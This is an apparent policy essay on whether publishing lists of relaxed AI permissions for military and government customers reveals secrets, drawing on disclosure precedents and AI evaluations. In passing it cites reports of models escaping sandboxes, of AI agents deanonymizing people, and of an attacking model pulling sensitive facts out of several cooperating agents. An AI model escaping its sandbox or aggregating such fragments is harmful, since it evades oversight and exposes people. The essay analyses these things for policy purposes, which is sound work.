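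Officials have also talked freely about how the military uses AI models. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that troops using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, as Vincent reported. A foreign analyst can learn from his remarks which models the military uses in one of its best-known AI systems and roughly how they compare, whereas the disputed phrase describes only what the Pentagon once asked for.

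### What the public cannot check

Americans still don't know the most important parts of the agreement: what the final contract says about refusals, what the added deliverables are, and how the oversight works. In September, Evans said that the red lines were in the signed agreement, but OpenAI has not published all of it. In March, Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security work, told a critic online, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

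Whether the Pentagon's intelligence agencies can use OpenAI's services is especially unclear. OpenAI said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that these agencies, such as the NSA, would not do so without a new agreement, but the contract language OpenAI quoted does not include that promise. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the promise was in the contract, because it would keep the tools from analysts working on the war with Iran. Carson is not a neutral critic, since he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic. Publishing the clause would settle the question.

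Even the full contract would not show how often the delivered model refuses, whether or not it included a clause requiring few refusals. A model delivered without such a clause could still be very compliant. Someone would have to test the model and publish the results. Those results would be more sensitive than the contract language because they would show an enemy what the system still refuses.

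### How fragments mislead

The draft dispute shows a drawback of disclosing a contract piece by piece. Both versions of OpenAI's contract contain the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The definition under it is readable in the first version, but everything under it is blacked out in the second. A reader who compares them would naturally infer that the hidden passage also calls for minimal refusal rates. Proponents of the mosaic theory worry about this kind of inference, but here it is false if OpenAI is telling the truth.

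The oversight section could similarly mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI accepted or obtained controls that its rivals did not. Biddle notes that none of the released documents about Google or xAI has such a section, but he also reports that the Pentagon had not yet released the other companies' contracts for classified networks, which might contain the same one.

Routine records can be just as confusing. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the public entry for OpenAI's contract, lists a potential value of $1,999,999, but the Pentagon announcement reproduced on the same page gives $200 million. An analyst who relied on the listed value would underestimate the project's size by a factor of 100. The entry also lists Las Vegas as the place of performance, although OpenAI will do most of the work around Washington, according to the entry's description.

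The summary line of the news report *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) wrongly calls the documents "leaked". The government released them in a lawsuit, which matters legally because a leak does not normally count as official acknowledgment.

Readers could also confuse the mission models with ChatGPT Mil, which the Pentagon launched eight days before The Intercept's story. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for unclassified paperwork, including travel forms. Nothing public shows that it is the model the disputed document describes.

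A foreign intelligence service can check such guesses against its other sources, and the United States loses little if the service guesses wrong. Voters and most legislators have fewer ways to check, so the confusion mainly harms the people disclosure is supposed to inform. The confusion may also be unfair to OpenAI, which many readers will now associate with a term it says it rejected.

An official list of permitted uses would have prevented some of this confusion, but it would probably have left out the Pentagon's original request, because such a list does not include rejected proposals. The public learned what the military had wanted only because of an apparent filing mistake.

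The Pentagon could settle the main dispute by releasing the final definition of "OpenAI Mission Models", even if it kept the rest of the section secret. If the only change was to delete the words about refusals, the final definition would reveal less than the version the Pentagon has already released.

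## What the cases imply for lists of relaxed AI behavior

Officials made an explicit mosaic argument in four of the seven cases: the detainee lists, the intelligence budget, the Arar report and the drone documents. They defended secrecy about cyber operations with related arguments about ambiguity and the damage that mere acknowledgment could do. In the two cases about AI companies, they do not appear to have used the theory.

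| Case | What came out | Predicted harm | Who decided | Public interest weighed? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 detainees | Names of the people facing criminal charges, but not the full list | Terrorists would learn the direction of the investigation | An appeals court, deferring to officials | No | Nobody could test the prediction |
| Intelligence budget | Yearly totals | Foreign services would trace trends and programs | A judge in 1999, Congress in 2007 | Not by the judge | Almost two decades of publication with no reported harm |
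| Arar report | Five of eight groups of disputed passages | Allies would share less, and readers could infer what Canadian intelligence knew | A Federal Court judge | Yes | The weighing changed the result for one group |
| Drone rules | Summaries, a legal memorandum and redacted rules | Enemies would learn who carried out strikes and prepare for them | Presidents, and courts where officials had already spoken | Not by the courts | Later presidents replaced the rules |
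| Cyber operations | A leaked directive, then official definitions and general descriptions | Adversaries would defend themselves better or retaliate | The leaker, then governments | At officials' discretion | In 2026 the US published a definition close to one it had classified in 2012 |
| Anthropic's exceptions | One category, then broader terms in a court ruling | None that officials stated | Anthropic, then a court | Not formally | A dispute about the limits, not about their disclosure |
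| OpenAI's contract | Areas of work and a disputed phrase | Military and commercial harm from the parts still blacked out | Pentagon reviewers, perhaps by mistake | Not formally | Confusion about which version was final |

The same prediction could succeed or fail depending on who judged it. In 1999 a court accepted the trend argument about the intelligence budget. Eight years later Congress required yearly publication, although nobody had disproved the argument. American courts ordered the release of some drone documents mainly because officials had already discussed the same matters in public. Only the Canadian judge compared the harm directly with the value of disclosure.

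No serious operational harm from these disclosures seems to have become public, but that does not show how often mosaic predictions come true, because governments mostly publish what they expect to be safe and may classify the evidence when they are wrong. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) mentions a real mosaic, in which an adversary could predict a third of bombing missions from routine flight filings. After an audit, changes to the filings reduced that to one mission in twenty. But those filings concerned actual flights, and a list of permissions contains nothing like them.

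### What makes a mosaic claim stronger

A more detailed entry reveals more because it fits fewer possible programs. This is evidently why, in President Obama's 2012 cyber directive, the order to identify targets was classified but the heading on offensive operations was not.

Information that is already public can make even a fairly detailed fact harmless to release, as with the Canadian report's many references to the FBI, but only if it covers the same fact. The Canadian judge allowed disclosure of the American agencies' interest in the investigation but not of Canada's interest in two other men, because readers would have learned more from official confirmation than they had from speculation.

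In the most convincing mosaics, the missing piece was usually a name, such as that of a person whose messages the NSA had intercepted or a university where the CIA's researchers worked. Likewise, the procurement record naming US Cyber Command as an OpenAI customer was more useful to an analyst than the phrase "minimal refusal rates".

Suppliers' identities can also leak in ways that a list's editor can't control. Al Ameen examined the public records that direct internet traffic to Palantir, the defense software company. Companies often add a code to these records to prove to a vendor that they own their web address. The records listed 23 vendors, including Anthropic and OpenAI, none of which appeared in the text Al Ameen had collected about Palantir. They do not show what Palantir uses a vendor's product for, or whether any government customer also uses it. But an agency worried about revealing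 its suppliers would have to check much more than a category list.

Visible changes from one list to the next can also point to a customer, if a new permission follows soon after a contract announcement.

### Two entries with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how detail and the baseline together affect how much a published list reveals. In the first example, a foreign analyst is 95% sure that a certain military uses AI in offensive cyber operations. In the second, she sees only a 10% chance that the military has a configuration for one named type of target. The table gives the chance that a published list would contain each entry if her suspicion were true and if it were false.

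| | Uses AI in offensive cyber | Has a configuration for one named type of target |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before reading the list | 95% | 10% |
| Chance of the entry if true | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of the entry if false | 10% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 9.5 | 47.5 |
| Belief after finding the entry | 99.4% | 84% |
| Belief after finding no such entry | 51% | 0.6% |

For the first entry, the odds start at 19 to 1. Multiplying by 9.5 gives 180.5 to 1, or about 99.4%. The entry is fairly strong evidence, but the analyst was already so sure that it hardly changes her mind, and she would probably have prepared for AI-assisted attacks anyway. For the second, the odds start at 1 to 9, and multiplying by 47.5 gives 47.5 to 9, or about 84%. She had doubted that the configuration exists but now expects that it does, and she might move money into protecting that type of target.

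The last row shows the effect of an omission. If the list had no entry for offensive cyber, the analyst's confidence would drop from 95% to about 51%, ten times the change that including the entry would cause. If the military did use AI for this, the omission would mislead her, which its commanders might welcome, but it would also mislead voters.

That calculation assumes that the publisher leaves out a true entry only 5% of the time. If the analyst thinks the government would hide a true entry half the time, finding no entry lowers her confidence only to about 91%. Marking a list as incomplete makes a missing entry weaker evidence in the same way, for citizens as well as adversaries.

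A government could go further and give every agency the same permissions, whether or not the agency needs them. Offensive cyber would then be on every agency's list, whether or not the agency used AI that way, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and reading the list would not change anyone's estimate. A citizen who thought there was a 30% chance that the tax authority was using AI to break into computers would still think the chance was 30%.

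Such a list would still show the public what the rules allow, which is enough for a debate about whether any agency should have a permission. But it would not show which agencies use that permission. A worse problem is that, to make the list true, the company would have to let the tax authority use its model for hacking just to hide that the military does. A single list for all government customers together avoids this because it reveals only that at least one of them has each permission, not which one.

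### Offensive cyber assistance

AI companies have published a good deal about how well their models can hack. The main source is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five tests of cyber capability, along with outside testing by the British government. It found that the model had become better at identifying software flaws but remained substantially behind another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, at exploiting them. A later card, for Mythos 5.1 and its sibling Fable 5.1, describes them as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released. That card was soon out of date too. In November, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the release of a newer model.

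The Opus 5 card also weakens the inference from permission to capability. Anthropic did not train that model specifically for cyber tasks and attributes its skill at them mostly to general improvement. If hacking ability comes with general ability, a foreign analyst should expect any leading model to have it, even without seeing a government permission.

Government testers publish results too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models on simulated networks that take a long chain of steps to attack. It also estimates a "time horizon", the longest task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold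 increase in a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or a little under threefold in a year. Two newer models then beat the faster trend.

One of them later cleared every simulation the institute had, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones because they lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. The results therefore show that a model can carry out a complete attack, but not that it would succeed against a ministry that is actively defending its network.

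A foreign service can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has released the files needed to run it, and test it against the service's own computers. In 2025 such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in AISI's cyber tests. In 2026 The Decoder put the gap at about four months. A few weeks of experiments with one of these models would be far more useful for planning a defense than a line in a published list reading "offensive cyber assistance".

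A government may have given its version extra training on secret tools, and no published system card would show the effect. That would be a good reason to hide the version's test results, but saying what the version is permitted to do does not reveal them. The mosaic objection to the broad entry is weak for the United States and Britain, since both acknowledge offensive cyber operations. It would be stronger for a country that has never admitted to such operations, and stronger for any country if the entry named an agency or a type of equipment.

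### The other four entries

Foreign intelligence analysis has been on Anthropic's public list since 2024, and Feldman (2026) writes in *The Collection Fallacy* that analysts increasingly use large language models in classified settings to process raw intelligence. The broad entry would surprise nobody. Readers could learn more from an entry naming a rare language, particularly if the customer were a small agency with few possible targets.

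This entry may conceal too much from the public. As Feldman explains, the American rules on intelligence collection assume that information moves in separate pieces that officials can trace, tag and delete, and AI systems no longer fit that assumption. A legislator who reads "foreign intelligence analysis" cannot tell what happens to Americans' messages included in the material. The publisher could add a sentence explaining this without revealing any target.

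An entry for handling classified text would reveal almost nothing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) had already reported that OpenAI's models would run on the Pentagon's classified network, where they would be of little use if they refused to read classified documents. The public would also gain little from the entry. Publishing the remaining refusals would be riskier, because an enemy could try to trigger them.

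"Weapons-related work" could mean anything from translating a repair manual to choosing whom to bomb. A foreign service already has good reason to expect that military AI is allowed to help with conventional weapons, because the 2025 Pentagon contracts covered applications from "warfighting" to logistics and military intelligence, according to The Intercept (2026). The Intercept also reported that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined when someone asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. Any foreign service can make the same request and guess that a military customer would want that refusal removed. By testing a public model on the ordinary work of an army, it could draft much of the category list itself.

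Biological weapons are a harder case. A defense laboratory might need a model that discusses dangerous pathogens in order to develop vaccines, but an entry for "biological weapons" could lead a rival to suspect a secret offensive program, which an international treaty forbids. Even if the suspicion were wrong, the rival might start a program of its own. Of the five broad categories, this is the only one where an entry could do serious harm without giving operational detail. The public also has a very strong interest in disclosure, because voters would want to know if their government had asked for help with such weapons. "Defensive research on biological threats" would be a better entry if it were true, but outsiders would need someone with access to confirm it.

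Of the entries on such a list, the one on domestic surveillance would benefit the public most and probably help foreign governments least. A foreign spy living in the country might learn something from it, but would already have assumed that the authorities use modern tools. The main difficulty is defining "mass domestic surveillance." Just Security, a national security law site, points out that the American government excludes from the term both the data it buys from commercial brokers and foreign intelligence programs that sweep up Americans' communications. A company using that definition could truthfully report that it forbids mass domestic surveillance while its model sorted through both kinds of data.

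OpenAI's published contract terms close part of this gap by barring deliberate tracking with purchased data. A useful entry would have to specify how it treats purchased data, incidental collection and data about foreigners in the country. That is more detail than the other entries need, but it concerns a legal definition and would not help anyone find out whom the government is watching.

### When AI puts the fragments together

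The best reply in favor of secrecy is that these judgments of harmlessness depend on how well people can combine fragments, and machines may soon do it much better. Adam Klein, a former chairman of the US government's Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, makes this argument somewhat reluctantly because he has often argued for more openness. In *AI and Declassification*, Klein (2024) expects foreign services to train language models on leaked, stolen and declassified American documents and use them to guess redacted text. The models might notice habits of wording that human readers miss, and they would let a few analysts examine far more documents.

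Klein's most troubling point is that a document officials release today must withstand analysis by whatever models exist in later years. Because a government can publish a withheld list later but cannot take back a published one, uncertainty about future models is a reason to wait.

Officials have started to consider how AI could help people piece together released information. Seldon's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* describes a thesis by Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. She notes that people who request records need not explain why, so someone could file many strategic requests and have AI combine the answers. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a trial of AI for classifying its own information. Lawrence (2026) notes in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that faster declassification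 could give adversaries more information to combine.

The best experimental support for the worry comes from work on anonymous internet users. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected 338 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, whose owners had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model summarized each person's posts, the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers, and an AI agent searched the web for the person. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 account owners (67%) and got 25 wrong. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

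The researchers also tested the agent on transcripts of interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two incorrectly. In a separate test of matching Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, a process built on language models found 45.1% of the matches with 99% of its answers correct, while an older technique found 0.1%.

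Lermen and colleagues attribute the danger mainly to lower cost, since the models used clues that a skilled investigator would also recognize. They also say their test accounts were easier to identify than typical anonymous ones, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages may not have been trying to hide.

A second experiment is closer to the mosaic theory's usual form. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, split sensitive facts among several AI agents so that none held enough to reveal anything. One agent might know customers' names, another what they had bought, and a third their insurance claims. Together these could show that a particular man was worried about his heart. An attacking model questioned the agents one by one. When the agents had only a basic defense, it succeeded in more than 60% of the sensitive cases across 119 scenarios.

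The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for combining the answers, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to what an uninformed attacker would achieve. In a real mosaic, working out which fragments belong together is often the hardest part. The defenses could also interfere with harmless work, a tradeoff familiar from disputes about secrecy. When the agents tried to guess the questioner's motives, they blocked 89% to 97% of the sensitive questions, but their success rate on harmless tasks fell to between 53% and 62%, from 65% or more with lighter defenses. When the agents voted on each question instead, they blocked 86% to 90% of the sensitive questions and succeeded on 66% to 70% of the harmless tasks.

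Al Ameen found that language models often fail to work out answers that the public record doesn't contain. The study used 16 invented companies, each with a complete set of private facts and a public record covering 18 months. Six readers, four of them language models, tried to answer 128 questions about each company, such as whether it was preparing to raise money. For 56 of the questions, no reader gave a correct answer about any company. Always guessing the most common answer got 479 of 1,842 scorable answers right. Every language model got fewer right, partly because the models often declined to answer.

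The four models did much better when Al Ameen added articles that plainly stated some of the private facts, each gaining roughly 200 to 255 correct answers. None was among the most capable models available, so a better one might have inferred more from the original records. Still, the result suggests that a model's success depends heavily on whether someone has written down the fact or something close to it.

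These experiments justify more caution about disclosures that contain many clues than about a short list of categories. A person who has posted for years leaves hundreds of clues, and the remaining text of a long redacted contract gives context for each redaction. A category list might contain ten short phrases that officials wrote for publication. AI can search for connections between those phrases and everything else online, but it can't extract a target or a success rate that those sources together don't imply.

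Easier aggregation also lets outsiders learn more without a published list. If someone can already use a model to infer from contracts and job advertisements that a military uses AI for hacking, confirming it on a list adds less than it would have before. Easier aggregation probably matters most for small countries and criminal groups that could never afford teams of analysts. China and Russia presumably had people studying American military AI long before language models could help.

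The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest when a list supplies the missing detail that connects other facts, such as a customer's name or the date of a new permission. An agency might once have hoped that nobody would notice the connection, but it should now assume that someone will find it using software.

AI could also make mosaic claims easier to test. Klein wants agencies to try language models on proposed releases, and Simmons makes a similar recommendation. An agency could give several models the public record and a set of sensitive questions, then repeat the exercise with the draft list added. If the models answered no more questions correctly the second time, the agency would have some evidence that the list was safe. If they could now identify a customer, the agency would know which line to change. The test could not prove a list safe, because foreign services have secret sources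 and will have better models later. But a judge could learn more from the results than from a sworn statement that harm is plausible.

### Ways to design a list

Broad categories are a natural first precaution, and some evidence suggests that they work. Al Ameen took 188 facts that an analysis program could recover from the invented companies' records and rewrote all but two as true but vaguer statements, such as "senior governance" instead of "Board of directors". The sentences for the other two had to be deleted. None of the four language models could then recover any of the facts they had found before. Deleting all the sentences worked equally well but required more editing and left gaps that a reader might notice.

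The test was easy because only one sentence supported each fact, whereas evidence of a real permission may appear in a contract, a job advertisement and a speech. Adding harmless true sentences without removing the originals hid nothing, so a government could not protect a revealing entry by surrounding it with dull ones.

Broad categories can hide the decision the public most wants to debate. "Military support" could cover both travel forms and the selection of targets. Klein mentions an old proposal by William Colby, a former CIA director, to release politically significant information and withhold technical detail. Klein doubts that officials would keep to this distinction, because they would be tempted to call difficult cases technical. An outside body could reduce that temptation by writing the category names, with the agency able to object only to particular words.

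Delayed release makes it harder to connect a new permission with an operation. But AI contracts are short. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon ran for two years, according to The Intercept, so a two-year delay would have kept its permissions secret until it ended. Voters and legislators would have learned of the decision too late to change it. Foreign services could also acquire better models during the delay, though the facts might be stale by then. For cyber operations, a delay of a few months after each new permission might be a reasonable compromise. For domestic surveillance, even a few months is hard to justify, because the people affected may want to challenge the permission in court.

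Publishing on fixed dates reveals less about timing, with a smaller loss to the public. If a list appears every January, a new line shows only that the permission began sometime in the previous year. The public waits about six months on average if new permissions arrive evenly, and up to a year at worst. Each list would need to include permissions that began and ended since the last one. Otherwise, an agency could avoid disclosure by ending a permission in December.

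The government should also keep to the schedule in years when the contents are awkward. Al Ameen recalls a retailer whose order numbers ran in sequence, which let investors estimate its sales. The firm began skipping numbers, and investors detected that too. A government that published nine categories every January and then switched to three would invite the same attention.

Congressional committees or an independent board could review the full list confidentially and check the parts that the public cannot see. They would need to compare the public categories with the detailed permissions, the contracts and the model's actual behavior, because a contract may permit something that the model refuses or forbid something that it readily does.

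Reviewers would be more useful if the public knew that something was missing. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) distinguishes deep secrets, whose existence outsiders do not suspect, from shallow ones, where people know that officials are withholding something but not what it is. People can challenge a shallow secret. The paper discusses remedies that include consulting Congress and "second-order disclosure", which means telling people that a secret exists without revealing its contents. For an AI list, second-order disclosure could be a standing note that the full version contains more categories. Publishing the exact number of extra categories each year would bring back the problem of visible changes.

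When Canadian oversight bodies remove a passage from a report, they insert a short general description in square brackets. The description's length does not indicate how long the original was. An AI list might similarly include "[a further use in intelligence collection]". Klein recommends that the body that wrote the report also write the description, and that the agency check only that it is unclassified. This would make it harder for an agency to make an embarrassing permission sound routine.

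The drawback of confidential review is that the public has to trust the reviewers. Members of Congress who read the legal memorandum on the boat strikes could not settle the public argument about it, because the text remained secret. A committee might also defer to the agency or lack the staff to test a model. The committee could still publish how many permissions it had examined and whether it had found any that the public categories failed to cover, so that voters would at least know the permissions had been reviewed.
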